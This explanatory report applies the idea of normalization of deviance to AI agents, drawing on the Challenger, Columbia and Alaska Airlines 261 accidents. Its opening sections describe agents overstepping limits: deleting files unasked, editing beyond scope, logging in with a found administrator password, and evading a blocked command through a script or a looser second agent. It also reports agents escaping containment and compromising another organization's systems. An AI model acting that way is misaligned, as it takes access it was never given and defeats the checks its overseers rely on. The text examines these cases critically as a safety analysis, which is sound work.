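# Normalization of deviance toward anomalous but harmless AI agent behavior

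## What is a harmless anomaly, and what does it mean to get used to one?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 with a fault its engineers knew about. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of thirty-three studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, and argues that the companies building AI are now repeating the pattern.

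AI agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, such as deleting a file or rewriting code outside the task, and usually no harm results. Do the people running these agents come to accept such actions because they did no damage, and does that acceptance make larger ones more likely? Some larger ones have already happened. Barkett and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their containment and compromised the production systems of another organization, Hugging Face.

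### How an agent acts, and what its operator sees

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or using other software. The model itself only produces text, so to do anything else it must call other programs, known as tools. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, describes how this works. A message at the start lists the available tools and explains how to address each one. The model writes a message to a tool, the program runs, and its output goes back into the conversation. The model reads the output and decides what to do next, repeating the process until it signals that it has finished. A request as short as "fix the failing test" can lead to dozens of these calls with no human message in between.

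Agents of this kind are now made for consumers as well as programmers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the "dot", a consumer agent that is always on, has its own computer and works across the apps its owner connects. The owner gives it goals and decides what it may do on its own.

Permissions determine which calls go through. Some come from the account the agent runs under, which can reach only certain files, databases or websites. Others come from the agent's software, which may show a permission prompt asking for approval before an action. Many products also offer an auto-approve setting that lets actions go ahead without individual approval.

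The operator (the person or team that runs or supervises the agent) can review the agent's actions after the fact. The records may include a log of tool calls, a "diff" that lists every changed line in the files, and the agent's own closing summary. These records are incomplete, because users see messages to and from tools only in some cases, according to OpenAI, and they see at most a summary of the reasoning that some models write out before they act. An operator may therefore find that the agent removed a folder but not learn why.

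### Four kinds of anomaly

A harmless anomaly is an agent action that causes no damage but departs from the standard that instructions, policy or a published specification had already set. Four kinds of departure matter most here, and the examples are hypothetical.

The Model Spec gives an example of unrequested deletion in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI fairly classes this as a misunderstanding of the task. The example also shows how much depends on the wording of a request, since asking for a tidy desktop is, in a sense, asking for something to be removed.

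An agent may make edits outside its task. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a memory leak in one image-processing function. The agent fixes the leak, then renames variables in three neighboring files and upgrades a library. The extra changes may be improvements, but the 2025 text required the model to keep to the agreed scope and ask before going beyond it, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest.

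**Using credentials or access nobody offered.** An agent has to compile a sales report, but its account can't read the sales database. It finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in and delivers a correct report. Nobody had hidden the password or offered it to the agent. The 2025 Spec listed expanding permissions among the side effects a model should minimize.

**Working around a block.** The agent's software blocks a command that deletes files, so the agent writes a short script with the same effect or hands the job to a second agent with looser limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, adds a note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegation or indirect action.

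An agent that deletes something it should have kept may have misread a vague request. Vagueness is a poor explanation when an agent works around a refusal, because the agent had already seen the refusal. An operator who dismisses the workaround is therefore overlooking a more serious anomaly than one who dismisses the deletion, even if neither action did any harm.

### Why nothing broke

Suppose an agent deletes a folder and the project carries on as before. There are three quite different ways for that to happen.

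The folder may have held temporary files that the software regenerates each time it runs, in which case the deletion was safe in itself. It may have held real work that somebody restored from version control, a system that stores earlier versions of a project. Or it may have held real work with no copy anywhere, and by luck nobody needed it again.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious damage but did not, because of chance or a safeguard outside the agent. The restored folder and the lucky one are both near misses if losing the work would have done serious damage, but the temporary files are not. All three look the same to somebody who checks only whether the project still runs.

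Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a partial guide by tying the need for monitoring to an action's stakes and reversibility, and to how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and remember past sessions. It lists deleting or overwriting data as irreversible and work in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, as reversible. But the same command can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. Version control protects only the files that somebody has added to it, so a deletion that takes two minutes to undo in one folder may destroy a week's work in the next. An operator who concludes from the first case that the agent's deletions "can always be undone" has learned that the folder was protected, but very little about the agent.

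Agents can also make their actions safe themselves. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks an assistant to get rid of old promotional emails, and OpenAI approves of the assistant proposing to archive them so that the user can get them back. The Model Spec also recommends backups and trial runs before irreversible steps. An action taken with such precautions belongs in the same category as the temporary files.

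An action that a safeguard stopped should count as a near miss if it would have had serious results without that safeguard. Not every blocked action meets this test, since people install safeguards so that mistakes won't matter. A working safeguard seems no cause for alarm when the agent is in a sandbox full of disposable data and can reach nothing outside it. There is more reason for concern when only one layer stood between the agent and real damage. Partnership on AI recommends several layers of control because no single layer catches everything.

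### Where the standard comes from

The most immediate standard for an agent's behavior is the user's instruction, which usually covers only the task itself. Company policy can cover more, for example with a rule that agents never touch the live customer database or that a person reviews every change. The specifications that developers publish for their models provide a more general standard behind both.

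The Model Spec ranks instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI currently writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents, which its *Model Release Notes* summarize as acting within an agreed scope, like a consultant under contract, and controlling and disclosing side effects. Under the October 2025 edition, a scope should settle which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Software should be able to check the scope, which should specify the permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, and include a timer after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope.

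In the October 2026 edition, a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override, now reads in part, "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real". It applies even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told the model otherwise. But the broader principle of controlling and communicating side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but he also relays the view of Opus, an AI model, that it changes little in practice because users could already do much the same. He considers the old and new documents similar overall.

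The other specification of this kind is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It describes the values and behavior the company intends, and warns that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". People can therefore judge an action's side effects and scope against what Anthropic intends, but the document doesn't promise that Claude will act as intended. Anthropic says one reason to publish it is that people can then tell which of Claude's behaviors are intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that a public target helps people judge whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature".

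Both documents are targets that models don't fully meet, even at the start. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for zero to three months ahead. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, notes that the latest edition still says production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and adds that people can find out how close the models come only by using them. Departures from the published standard are therefore expected, and how people respond to them is more informative. Where training has taught a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI says it treats the mismatch as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the Spec.

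The second of those remedies, rewriting the rule, is the honest course when the rule turns out to be wrong. But a developer could also rewrite a rule because models kept breaking it and no harm followed, which would be normalization of deviance. Publishing the new rule at least makes the change visible, an advantage that OpenAI claims for written rules.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. That latitude is sensible for an agent that works alone for hours, but it also makes departures from expected behavior harder to prove, because the agent can defend nearly any unrequested cleanup as a use of its judgment.

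Many users have no written standard of their own. Someone with a coding agent on a home laptop has typed a request and perhaps picked a setting. The developer's specification still covers the model, but it does little for a person who has never opened it. Barkett and colleagues observe that common practice becomes the baseline in the industry where no mature standard exists. The same can presumably happen to one person, who comes to judge what an agent may do by what it did last week. Such a user can get used to anomalies, but it is hard to show afterwards that their standard changed if nobody had defined it.

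### Getting used to it

Normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term, is narrower than habit. In the summary by Barkett and colleagues, a practice that violates safety norms "becomes, through repeated non-disaster, redefined as normal". For agents, the term therefore applies when four conditions hold: a standard existed, people saw a departure from it, they accepted the departure because no harm followed, and that acceptance became the new standard. This can happen without anyone being reckless. The people who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

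In an invented example, a team uses an agent to maintain an online shop, with a written rule that the agent may change only the files a task requires. Somebody asks it to speed up the checkout page. It does, but it also deletes a folder of invoice templates, which it describes as "stale" in its summary. A developer notices the deletion in the diff, restores the folder from version control in two minutes and posts a joke about spring cleaning. Nobody asks whether the team could have recovered a folder that wasn't under version control.

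A month later the agent has deleted four more folders. Whoever reviews the changes restores what the shop needs and says nothing about the rest. When a new colleague asks whether the agent is supposed to delete folders, someone answers that it always does.

People often let a single oddity pass, so the joke on Monday was not yet normalization. The answer to the new colleague is much better evidence of it, because it passes the practice on as the way things are done, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

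If the developer never opened the diff, the problem is instead automation complacency, the tendency to check a usually reliable machine too little. Her standard hasn't changed, and she would be annoyed to learn about the templates. The second condition fails because nobody saw the departure.

Or say the software did ask her before each deletion, along with forty other questions that morning, and she clicked yes to all of them. This is alert fatigue, in which people get so many warnings that they stop reading them. In 2025, OpenAI advised against scopes so narrow that constant confirmations "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Partnership on AI also warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people it should help. A complacent operator needs to look more often, but extra prompts would make a fatigued operator worse, so she needs fewer and better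 ones.

The agent may also have changed while the people stayed the same. Developers replace and adjust models often, and a new version may simply delete more readily. Such shifts can surprise the developer too. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. To tell this apart from normalization, one could show the shop's team the log of that first Monday again. The change is in the agent if the deletion bothers them as much as it would have before they ever used the agent, but if they can't see why anyone would mind, they have changed. Both may have happened, and fatigue can add to normalization, because a tired reviewer who misses half the deletions will find the rest easier to approve.

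A deliberate decision to allow the behavior is the hardest case to distinguish from normalization. Suppose the team had met after the first deletion, confirmed that version control covered every folder the agent could reach, tested a restore, and written down that the agent may remove unused folders there and nowhere else. The agent's logs and the number of complaints from reviewers would then be the same as in the original story, and an outsider would have to ask for the meeting notes to tell the two teams apart.

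## How did NASA come to accept damaged O-rings?

NASA reviewed the damage to the shuttle's O-rings before one flight after another, ran tests and wrote down its reasons for continuing to fly, but Diane Vaughan argues that it normalized the damage anyway. Her fullest account is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), an enlarged edition of her 1996 book. It treats the launch as a disastrous mistake and rejects misconduct as the explanation. Much of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, which questioned the participants in 1986 and published their memos.

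### The joint and its seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and crews stacked the segments at the launch site. At each connection, called a field joint, the rim of one segment fit into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure would push the putty inward, compressing the air behind it and forcing the primary O-ring tightly into the gap. A secondary O-ring sat behind the primary in case it failed. A similar joint attached the nozzle.

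According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Any erosion by the gas was therefore a departure from the design.

Some engineers distrusted the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened under load, although it had calculated that the joint would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered much. Marshall's managers took until 1982 to accept that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. That December they moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", where the R stood for redundant, to "Criticality 1", which meant that the failure of one seal could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA required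 a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still considered the joint redundant in all but the worst cases.

### What the inspections found

Engineers could only inspect the O-rings after a flight, by taking the boosters apart. They first found erosion after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when gas had eroded the primary ring of a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inch (1.3 millimeters). This was the deepest erosion ever found on such a ring. Marshall didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight.

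The main cases in the Rogers Commission's record are these:

| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 12, 1981 | 70°F | Field joint: primary ring eroded 0.053 inch |
| 41-B | February 3, 1984 | 57°F | Field joint: primary ring charred up to 0.05 inch deep; erosion in a nozzle joint |
| 51-C | January 24, 1985 | 53°F | Two field joints: soot past the primary ring; first heat damage to a secondary ring |
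| 51-B | April 29, 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle joint: primary ring eroded 0.171 inch and never sealed; secondary eroded 0.032 inch |
| 61-A | October 30, 1985 | 75°F | Two field joints: soot past the primary ring; erosion in a nozzle joint |
| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and one nozzle joint; soot past the primary ring in the other nozzle joint |

Soot behind a ring worried engineers more than a scorched surface did, because soot meant that gas had leaked past the ring before it sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, said the grease between the rings on 51-C had turned black "just like coal".

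A safety check caused some of the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. While the test pressure stayed at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, field joints had problems on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised it to 200 pounds for 41-B, more than half of the missions had erosion or soot in a field joint. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then shot through the holes in narrow jets. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure, because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that didn't seal. That decision was defensible, but the test also gave everyone a familiar explanation for erosion, which probably made the next burned ring less alarming.

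Cold was the other suspected cause. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint's movement at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

### How one acceptance supported the next

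Vaughan describes the decisions about the joint as a cycle of five steps. A signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The problem was that in each cycle the group judged new damage against what it had accepted in the previous one, so it gradually stopped discussing the original expectation of no damage.

After flight 41-B in February 1984, Thiokol found a charred O-ring and filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held 3,000 pounds per square inch. On March 30, NASA's top-level review approved the next flight, 41-C, while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In under two months, the tolerable amount of erosion had gone from none to 0.090 inch. The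 shuttle flew a week later and again came back with O-ring erosion.

Mission 51-C launched in January 1985 after a record cold spell. A week later Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, sent an urgent message asking for a list of every past O-ring incident and the reasons for accepting each one. In its review, Thiokol said for the first time that low temperature made leakage more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's managers had an eighteen-page analysis by then, but the top-level review on February 21 received a single page, which called the risk acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy", cited the 41-C review, and left out temperature. The next shuttle flew in April.

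That citation is the best single piece of evidence for Vaughan's cycle. The reviewers relied on a decision about milder damage, even though they were reviewing a new kind of damage in a joint that NASA had officially stopped calling redundant more than two years earlier.

Then 51-B's nozzle ring lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and only the secondary ring held the gas back. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody resolved the problem or showed that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for six consecutive flights, and again for *Challenger*. He reasoned that the ring had never been able to seal, that the weaker leak test had missed this, and that a test at 200 pounds would catch such a ring in future. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, asked why anyone still trusted the erosion analysis for the field joint when it had just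 failed for the nozzle. Mulloy answered that field joints already got the stronger test. Another commissioner suggested that NASA had raised its criteria for flight as the damage grew, and Mulloy agreed that it had when the primary seal failed.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight, and they asked for a conference call with Marshall. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which reviewed the launch decision after NASA lost a second shuttle, counted 34 participants at three sites.

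The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from testimony. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings and slow the seal, and he compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. That was the temperature on 51-C, the flight whose blackened grease had alarmed Boisjoly, so even the engineers who wanted a delay had treated a flight with damaged O-rings as the limit of safe experience.

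George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Somebody pointed out that 61-A had leaked soot at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that 51-C had leaked far more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

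Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launch, and Thiokol came back on the line to tell NASA. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol was unable to do.

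The participants had looked for a temperature effect only among flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found that damage was more common at lower temperatures. Field joints had shown heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F. The commission concluded that the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

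### Why nobody stopped it

In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan attributes the pattern to a combination of work-group culture, production pressure and structural secrecy.

The people who worked on the boosters saw anomalies on many parts after every mission, so an anomaly alone didn't alarm them. The evidence from the O-rings was also hard to interpret. A flight with O-ring damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The cold before 51-C seemed like a freak event that wouldn't happen again. By 1985 erosion was so common that it seemed normal for the joint, and each safe landing strengthened the group's belief that it could tolerate the problem.

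Production pressure, meaning the demands of schedule and cost, helped keep that belief in place. NASA needed a steady flight rate to secure its annual funding from Congress. It still grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The pressure affected how NASA handled ambiguous problems, because the schedule left no time to study thoroughly something the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Thiokol did set up a task force on the seals in August 1985, but in October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report on its progress with the word "HELP!"

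Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and hierarchy keep people from seeing what others in the organization know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Senior officials depended on the project engineers for their analysis, and each level of review received a shorter version than the one below. In one case, eighteen pages became one. Vaughan overstates her case when she says that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, which is her reason for ruling out the simpler explanation that individuals kept bad news from their bosses. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, called it "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Rogers Commission that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 had he known that the joint had lost its backup. Their testimony better fits her narrower claim that the organization's structure hid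 how serious the problem was.

In the National Archives, Vaughan found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and that people consistently followed it. She tells Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had chosen NASA as a case of an organization breaking rules, and that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". NASA's rules provided for the waivers, which look like rule-breaking, and Mulloy had the authority to sign them. People who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety, and this gave them one more reason for confidence.

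Some rules were broken, however. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that the O-ring constraint was never reported there. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. One of them, Brian Russell, wrote the request. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy called an error. These lapses are evidence against the claim that everyone followed procedure, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone approved the launch believing it would probably fail.

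### A safety factor of three

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and disputed the safety margin NASA relied on in an appendix of his own, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had noted that the erosion on 51-C reached one third of the ring's radius, while a ring in a test failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three".

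Feynman replied that engineers use "safety factor" to mean something else. A bridge with a safety factor of three carries its intended load without damage and has strength in reserve for overloads or flawed material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the intended load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong and could not be used to infer safety.

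He also argued that NASA could not reliably predict the erosion. Nobody understood why it was deep on one flight and absent on the next, so nobody could rule out erosion three times deeper on the one after. NASA did have a mathematical model, but it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value, so erosion of twice the prediction was quite plausible. The predicted maximum was 0.090 inch and the tested limit was 0.095, so an error of that size would be many times the margin.

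Feynman found that standards had also loosened for the main engines, which a different company built. The original rule certified a part for half the time that two samples had run without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. This removed the safety factor of two and let blades run for as long as it had taken one to crack. A later argument was that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke. This supports Vaughan's account because it suggests that the loosening of standards wasn't limited to one team at Marshall.

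Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is "little comfort for the next". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison relies on hindsight, because a person who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff thought each flight was safe. The comparison does fail as a description of their state of mind, but Feynman used it to criticize inferring safety from past success. He also wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion, which is close to what Vaughan found.

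### The foam strikes on *Columbia*

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken through the heat protection on the left wing. The design specifications did not allow foam strikes, just as they had not allowed burned O-rings. But foam had struck shuttles throughout the program, and they had kept landing safely, with ground crews replacing damaged tiles between flights.

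The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger departures from the design. Engineers labeled foam strikes "in-family", meaning within that experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank and postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight. When engineers saw the strike on *Columbia* and asked for satellite images of the wing, managers turned them down. As on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the people with doubts had to prove the danger. They had to show a "mandatory need" for the images, which they could not do without the images.

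Booster engineers had written a series of memos expressing concern about O-rings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar trail of memos about foam. By that measure, normalization had gone further in 2003, since hardly anyone was still objecting before Columbia's last flight.

The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory, because she worked on its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006). *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) identifies her as the main author of chapter 8, which compares the two accidents. The foam history is still separate evidence, since it involved a different part of the shuttle and mostly new managers. Vaughan also correctly predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book, on the grounds that NASA was reproducing the social conditions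 behind the first.

### Were the managers to blame?

Some people on the call blamed the managers. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission in 1986, ten years before Vaughan's book, that the launch was "clearly a management decision" and that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to act.

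Vaughan argues that the decision that night rested on years of earlier decisions to accept the damage, in which engineers had taken part. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her. He described some of the test data as his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", and he said he would never deny managers the right to overrule an engineer. Chapter 8 of the *Columbia* report adds that the participants had no procedure for reopening a risk assessment on the eve of a launch, so they fell back on the habits of formal review, which required numbers. That explains why photographs of black grease counted for so little. It doesn't fully explain why missing proof counted in favor of launching, when both Lund and Boisjoly said the usual rule was the reverse, so normalization accounts for that half hour less well than for the years before the launch.

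Another difficulty is that the group never fully agreed. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 of a catastrophe with "loss of human life", and Ebeling told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concedes that not all engineers accepted the risk in those last months, but says the managers' view was dominant. Focusing on the dominant view is reasonable, since it decided whether the shuttle flew, but it makes the theory harder to refute because a few dissenters no longer count as evidence against it.

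According to Chapter 8, an explanation based on culture and structure doesn't excuse individuals, though critics may feel it does. The chapter says that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions", but that replacing them isn't enough. After *Challenger*, the managers responsible for the decision moved to other posts or retired early, and NASA rewrote many of its procedures. But the programs still funded the safety offices that were supposed to check them, as Vaughan notes, and budget cuts brought back the schedule pressure.

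### What a case has to show

The deviance that NASA normalized began in the hardware. The O-rings did something the design ruled out, and people who mostly followed their protocols came to accept it. People now often use "normalization of deviance" for plain rule-breaking, such as a crew skipping a checklist until it becomes a habit. Even a Columbia Magazine article about Vaughan explains the term as departures from "safety protocols" that become ingrained. The difference matters for AI agents because an operator can follow every company procedure and still come to accept an agent's anomalous behavior.

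The four conditions for normalization come from the O-ring record, where they were met one at a time. The first condition, a standard, was met before the first flight, when engineers expected that no hot gas would reach the rings. Without that standard, the first burned ring would still have been a surprise, but it would not have counted as a deviation.

In November 1981, engineers found O-ring damage and measured it. They could not do the same after the fourth shuttle flight because its boosters sank at sea. Any damage on that flight may have been just as bad, but engineers could not get used to damage they had not seen.

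By March 1984 NASA had accepted the damage because no harm had followed. This condition is the hardest to establish, since the official reason was a calculation and a laboratory test. But the engineers didn't understand the erosion. Their safety margin was limited, and a series of safe landings made it look sufficient. They would have had good grounds for changing the standard if they had understood the process and shown that the erosion could not go deeper.

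The acceptance became the new standard in February 1985, when the review of worse damage on 51-C cited the 41-C decision as a reason to fly. If NASA had treated 41-C as a single exception and judged the soot on 51-C against the original design, the fourth condition would not have been met.

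## How can a system drift toward failure when each step looks reasonable?

NASA's engineers had a burned ring to examine each time they accepted more damage, but an organization can also use up its safety margin with no damaged part to explain away. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes this drift as a slow movement toward an accident through many small changes, each of which makes sense to the people who make it.

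### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta to Seattle dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker treats the crash as a case of drift.

Pilots trim an MD-83, or balance it so that it holds its pitch, by tilting the small wing on its tail. A motor did this by turning a long screw, the jackscrew, through a fixed nut. Mechanics had to grease the threads regularly. They also measured the "end play", the looseness between screw and nut, to check how far the threads had worn. No other part could do the job if the threads gave way. According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a US Federal Aviation Administration review of the accident, about 90 percent of the nut's thread thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off.

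Alaska Airlines had been lengthening the intervals between greasings and between measurements for more than a decade. The figures below come from *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. Hours are flight hours.

| Year | Time between lubrications | Time between end play checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | 500 hours (1987) | 5,000 hours (1985) |
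| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 hours | no change |
| 1994 | 1,600 hours | no change |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |

The lubrication interval grew fivefold in nine years, and the interval between end play checks nearly doubled. Dekker describes a larger increase in the lubrication interval because he starts from 300 hours, the figure in the manufacturer's 1964 certification papers. The manufacturer's first maintenance plans for airlines already allowed 600 to 900 hours, so Alaska's 500 in 1987 was relatively cautious.

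Each extension had a justification, or at least an approval. In 1996 Alaska showed its FAA inspector that the manufacturer now recommended lubrication only every 3,600 hours, and he accepted the new interval. Mechanics did the end play check at every second "C check", a large scheduled inspection, so its interval changed whenever the C check's did. The airline presented the maintenance histories of five airplanes to extend the C check in 1996, and nobody considered the end play check separately. The NTSB objected that a lack of recorded problems was no reason to inspect a critical part less often. Three weeks after the crash, the airline still defended its lubrication interval as the result of "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000).

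In September 1997, mechanics measured the end play on the airplane that later crashed and got 0.040 inch, exactly the permitted maximum. They measured again, got 0.033 inch, and returned the airplane to service. It flew for nearly 9,000 more hours, and its next check wasn't due until March 2000, two months after the crash. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, mechanics would have measured the threads again at least 1,800 hours before the accident.

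Dekker writes that nobody violated any rules in extending the intervals between checks. That is fair to the people who set the intervals, but it leaves out some of what went wrong during maintenance. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had greased the jackscrew adequately at its last scheduled service, and the airline measured end play with a homemade tool that, by Dekker's account, fell far short of the manufacturer's specifications. The long intervals made such lapses far more dangerous, because when mechanics grease a part often, the old grease can protect it through one missed service.

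### Five features of drift

Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists five features that together may characterize drift. The first is scarcity and competition. An airline loses money while an airplane sits in a hangar, and it can calculate what a longer interval between maintenance checks saves, but it has no comparable figure for the safety it gives up. Managers therefore get quick, precise feedback about cost and hardly any about risk. After a year without trouble, the longer interval seems not to have reduced safety.

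The changes also come in small steps, and people judge each one against the step before. In 1991 Alaska Airlines' new lubrication interval was 20 percent longer than the previous one but 140 percent longer than the 1987 interval. Not every step was small, though, since the airline doubled the interval in 1988, by the NTSB's figures. Somebody could have questioned that increase without knowing about the later extensions.

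When a system is sensitive to starting conditions, a minor early choice can have large effects much later. Dekker's example is NASA's decision to reclassify foam strikes on the shuttle from a flight safety issue to a maintenance issue. The jackscrew seems to be another example. The first maintenance plans for airlines left out the lubrication interval of 300 to 350 hours from certification and gave 600 to 900 hours instead. When an industry committee later settled on 3,600 hours, it didn't consider even the interval in those plans, and the manufacturer's design engineers didn't know about the new figure.

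Dekker uses "unruly technology" to mean equipment whose behavior in use nobody can fully predict from studying its parts. The jackscrew was a simple device, yet within about a year of the first flights, airlines reported that it was wearing faster than the manufacturer had predicted. AI agents are much harder to predict. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that agents pursue goals in ways a human colleague wouldn't, and that more capable models may be harder to reason about. He expects companies to let agents repair failing software anyway, which will require giving them permission to act without a human.

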